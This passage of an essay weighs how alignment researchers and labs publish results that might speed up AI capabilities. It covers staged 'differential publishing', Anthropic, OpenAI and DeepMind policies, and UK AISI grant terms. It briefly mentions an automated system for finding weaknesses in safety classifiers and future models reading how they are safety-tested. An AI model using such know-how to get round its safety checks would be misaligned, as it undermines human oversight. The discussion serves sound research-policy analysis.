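A restricted archive would suit written results better. Authors would deposit papers that only approved readers could open, as Gregory Breit's committee circulated withheld physics papers to a limited group. Dated deposits would help authors who worry, as Joliot did, about losing credit, and a record of who opened each paper would make leaks a little easier to trace. But somebody would have to run the archive and choose its readers, and the field's most dangerous results would all be in one place, where a thief or careless administrator could expose them all.

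### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend a much less restrictive policy. They want researchers to show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people and organisations first, and to publish low-risk work widely. They describe publishing as a series of steps, each reaching more readers than the last.

| Step | Who reads it | What the author gains |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | A small trusted circle, usually without newcomers | Feedback from people working on similar problems |
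| Post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | The public, but with an unusually high share of people who care about alignment | Discussion across the alignment field |
| Preprint server | The public, including academics | Recognition of the work as academic research |
| Top conference | A larger and more varied academic audience | Reputation among academics |

Social media is hard to place in this order because a post meant for a few hundred alignment researchers can reach a far larger audience. Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training examples, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

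Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from sharing research with a fairly small community of people working on similar topics. The benefits of sharing it more widely are either vaguer, such as building up the field, or more personal, such as the citations an academic career requires. An author can therefore ask, before each wider release, what benefit the extra readers would bring.

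Separating the steps also clears up some disagreements. James Payor thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing outside a local group. This surprised Nanda, whose impression was that interpretability researchers got too few papers into conferences, though they might write too many blog posts. Payor then explained that by "publish" he had meant putting work on the internet at all and promoting it through a company's Twitter account. They had been talking partly about different steps, though they still disagreed about the value of reaching outsiders.

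Suppose a researcher finds that a small open model uses a familiar kind of circuit to track open brackets. Hobbhahn and Chan consider another example of a known circuit to be very low-risk, so she can post it on the Alignment Forum and a preprint server and submit it to a conference. Sending it to trusted reviewers first would only waste their time.

Suppose a researcher studying superposition finds that a small change to one layer lets her model reach the same accuracy for half the training cost. She describes the finding in a private document and sends it to three senior people. They consider how much it would help alignment, how soon others would find it and whether she could publish part of it. For example, she might explain how the model packs its concepts together but leave out the change to the layer, provided a good engineer couldn't work it out from the explanation. If they can't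 agree, she delays publication.

The reviewers will also struggle to tell whether the danger is real. Many tricks that work in a small model fail in a large one, and if this one fails too, she is withholding a useful paper for very little benefit. But only a group with a lot of computing power can test it in a large model, and the groups with the most are the companies that would profit from the trick.

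An author's choice of reviewers could determine whether she publishes. The people who gave Hobbhahn and Chan their opinions included Richard, who would publish almost everything, and Soares, who would close the whole field if he could. The author still makes the decision, so someone eager to publish can keep asking until a reviewer agrees. Conjecture made it harder to do this by requiring consent from everyone on a project, as well as from outsiders, before releasing anything.

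The differences between the public steps probably matter less than they did in 2023. A forum post and a conference paper attract different people, but a company's AI systems can search both for useful ideas. Hobbhahn and Chan expected future models to read published research, including descriptions of how people test them for safety, and doubted that any filter would be fully reliable. If a result needs restricting, a forum post is therefore not much safer than a conference paper, and the important decision is whether to share the result beyond the private document.

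### What the laboratories do

Anthropic's stated rule for publishing depends on the purpose of the research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) separates "capabilities" work, which makes models better at any sort of task, from two kinds of safety work. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF. "Alignment science" studies whether models are really aligned and how well those methods work, and it includes mechanistic interpretability. The company generally doesn't publish capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It described releasing a "steady stream" of safety research but didn't promise to publish every result.

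These categories don't settle the difficult cases. Anthropic counts research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities work, so it would presumably withhold the more efficient layer in the example above. But the discovery of induction heads was alignment science, and others used it to design more efficient models. Anthropic accepts that RLHF has economic value but insists that it was safety research, partly because Constitutional AI and other later methods depended on it. The company says it formally reviews difficult cases, so the categories are probably only a starting point.

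Anthropic's visible practice is broadly consistent with the rule. In May 2025 it released open-source tools that outsiders can use on open models to trace some of the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it commits to using interpretability when it assesses whether Claude is aligned, and to publishing the findings in its system cards, which describe new models, or in its risk reports.

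A later edition of the roadmap has an example of partial publication, in which Anthropic reported on an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safety classifiers. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took a day or two, while the human competition had taken weeks or months. The company plans to publish more detail later. For now, outsiders know that such a system can work, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, but they would have to build it themselves.

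Outsiders can't count the papers Anthropic withholds, so they can't check how it applies its rule about capabilities.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its ordinary publishing and make sharing safety research more important. More recently, in a statement quoted in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI said its support for a British alignment fund would help strengthen "a broader research ecosystem". Neither statement includes a rule for publishing a safety result that would also make models cheaper to train.

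In February 2025, Google said it was committed to sharing what it learned about responsible AI through publications and discussion with others (Google, 2025). But less than two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

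According to the newspaper account quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI have to wait six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers entirely, including comparisons with competitors that make its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind replied, according to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, that the changes show researchers early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

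If these reports are right, the restrictions protect Google's commercial position and do little to slow AI down. If a finding speeds up research by 1 per cent, keeping it from everyone else for six months delays their progress by less than two days, and DeepMind can use it in the meantime. The restriction on unflattering comparisons is worse for safety. Evidence that one company's model is easier to misuse than its rivals' would help customers and regulators and do very little for capabilities, so differential publishing would normally mean releasing it.

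### What a public funder requires

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes only part of its work. It has released results from its tests of leading models and the software framework it built to evaluate them, but says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive.

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers with money from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million. It has since grown to £27 million for about 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

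AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says reviewers judge proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Under practical use, it asks applicants how they will spread their findings, share them with the people who need them or apply them. The feasibility criterion mentions risks, but none of the five criteria covers whether the research might speed up capabilities. Other funders in the coalition can add their own criteria.

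DSIT, the government department behind AISI, has a standard agreement for the projects it funds directly. The institution that receives the grant owns whatever it produces. The government gets an irrevocable, free, worldwide licence to use that material in support of other projects, including by publishing it and letting others use it. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirms that applicants can't negotiate these terms.

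Under the DSIT grant agreement, a grantee who by chance found a cheaper way to train models couldn't rely on owning the result to keep it private. The grantee would have to send DSIT monthly performance reports and a final report on the key findings. DSIT can release information about the grant under freedom of information law without consulting the grantee, and it alone decides what is exempt.

The agreement allows for some secrecy, because its definition of confidential information includes what the parties develop during the project. But it gives the government a lot of influence over what happens to a dangerous result, and the researcher may have thought about the danger much more than the officials have. A funder could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on whom to consult if a project produces a result that would make AI more capable.

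### When people and employers change

All the private arrangements rely on people keeping a promise after their circumstances change. Geoffrey Irving took his experience of RLHF from OpenAI to DeepMind and later became AISI's chief scientist. Nothing suggests that he broke a confidence, but people who move can't leave their understanding behind. If a network of 100 people loses and replaces ten members a year, after five years up to 50 former members will know some of its secrets, and the network will have little means of enforcing their promises.

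Formal agreements deal with changes of employer or ownership mainly by withdrawing funding. If a researcher with an Alignment Project grant moves to another university, AISI ends the funding agreement. DSIT can suspend a grant or demand repayment if a takeover of the recipient raises national security concerns. These measures don't recover what the researcher or the new owner has already learned.

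An organisation can also change its aims without changing owners. Suppose six organisations promise not to use each other's findings for capabilities, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of abandoning the promise. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six are still keeping it after five years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. But competition probably links their decisions, because once one organisation breaks the promise, the others have more reason to follow. The agreement might therefore hold for several years and then collapse quickly.

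Matuschak's *Anthropic* criticised the company's 2023 statement for not discussing incentives. He expected Anthropic's founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and thought a claim to resist that pressure needed a much longer defence. He also asked whether other laboratories would take any notice of the safety work Anthropic published. If they don't, releasing a result widely gives up control of it without gaining the main benefit.

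Outsiders may not know what an organisation has promised, and private remarks are poor evidence of whether it broke a promise or never made one. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front in capabilities without leading. The commenter couldn't tell whether the release of Claude fitted this, because Claude seemed better than any public system but perhaps not better than rivals' unreleased ones. Critics have since accused Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models, then advancing the frontier without acknowledging a change of policy.

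A promise not to use a result is harder to check than a promise not to publish it. A leaked paper leaves a copy that others may find, but a company that uses the result to train a better model may leave no visible trace, since the leading laboratories publish little about how they build their models. An auditor with access to the training code could look for signs that the result was used, but would first have to be told what it is, so one more person would know it.

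A network could reduce these risks by admitting only people who don't train large models and have no financial stake in a company that does, in line with Stephen Casper's advice about risky research. Members might still join such a company later, so secrets that only need to last a few months would be easier to keep. But secrecy gains the most time for results that nobody else would find for years, and over that period members are much more likely to change jobs, and organisations are much more likely to change their aims.
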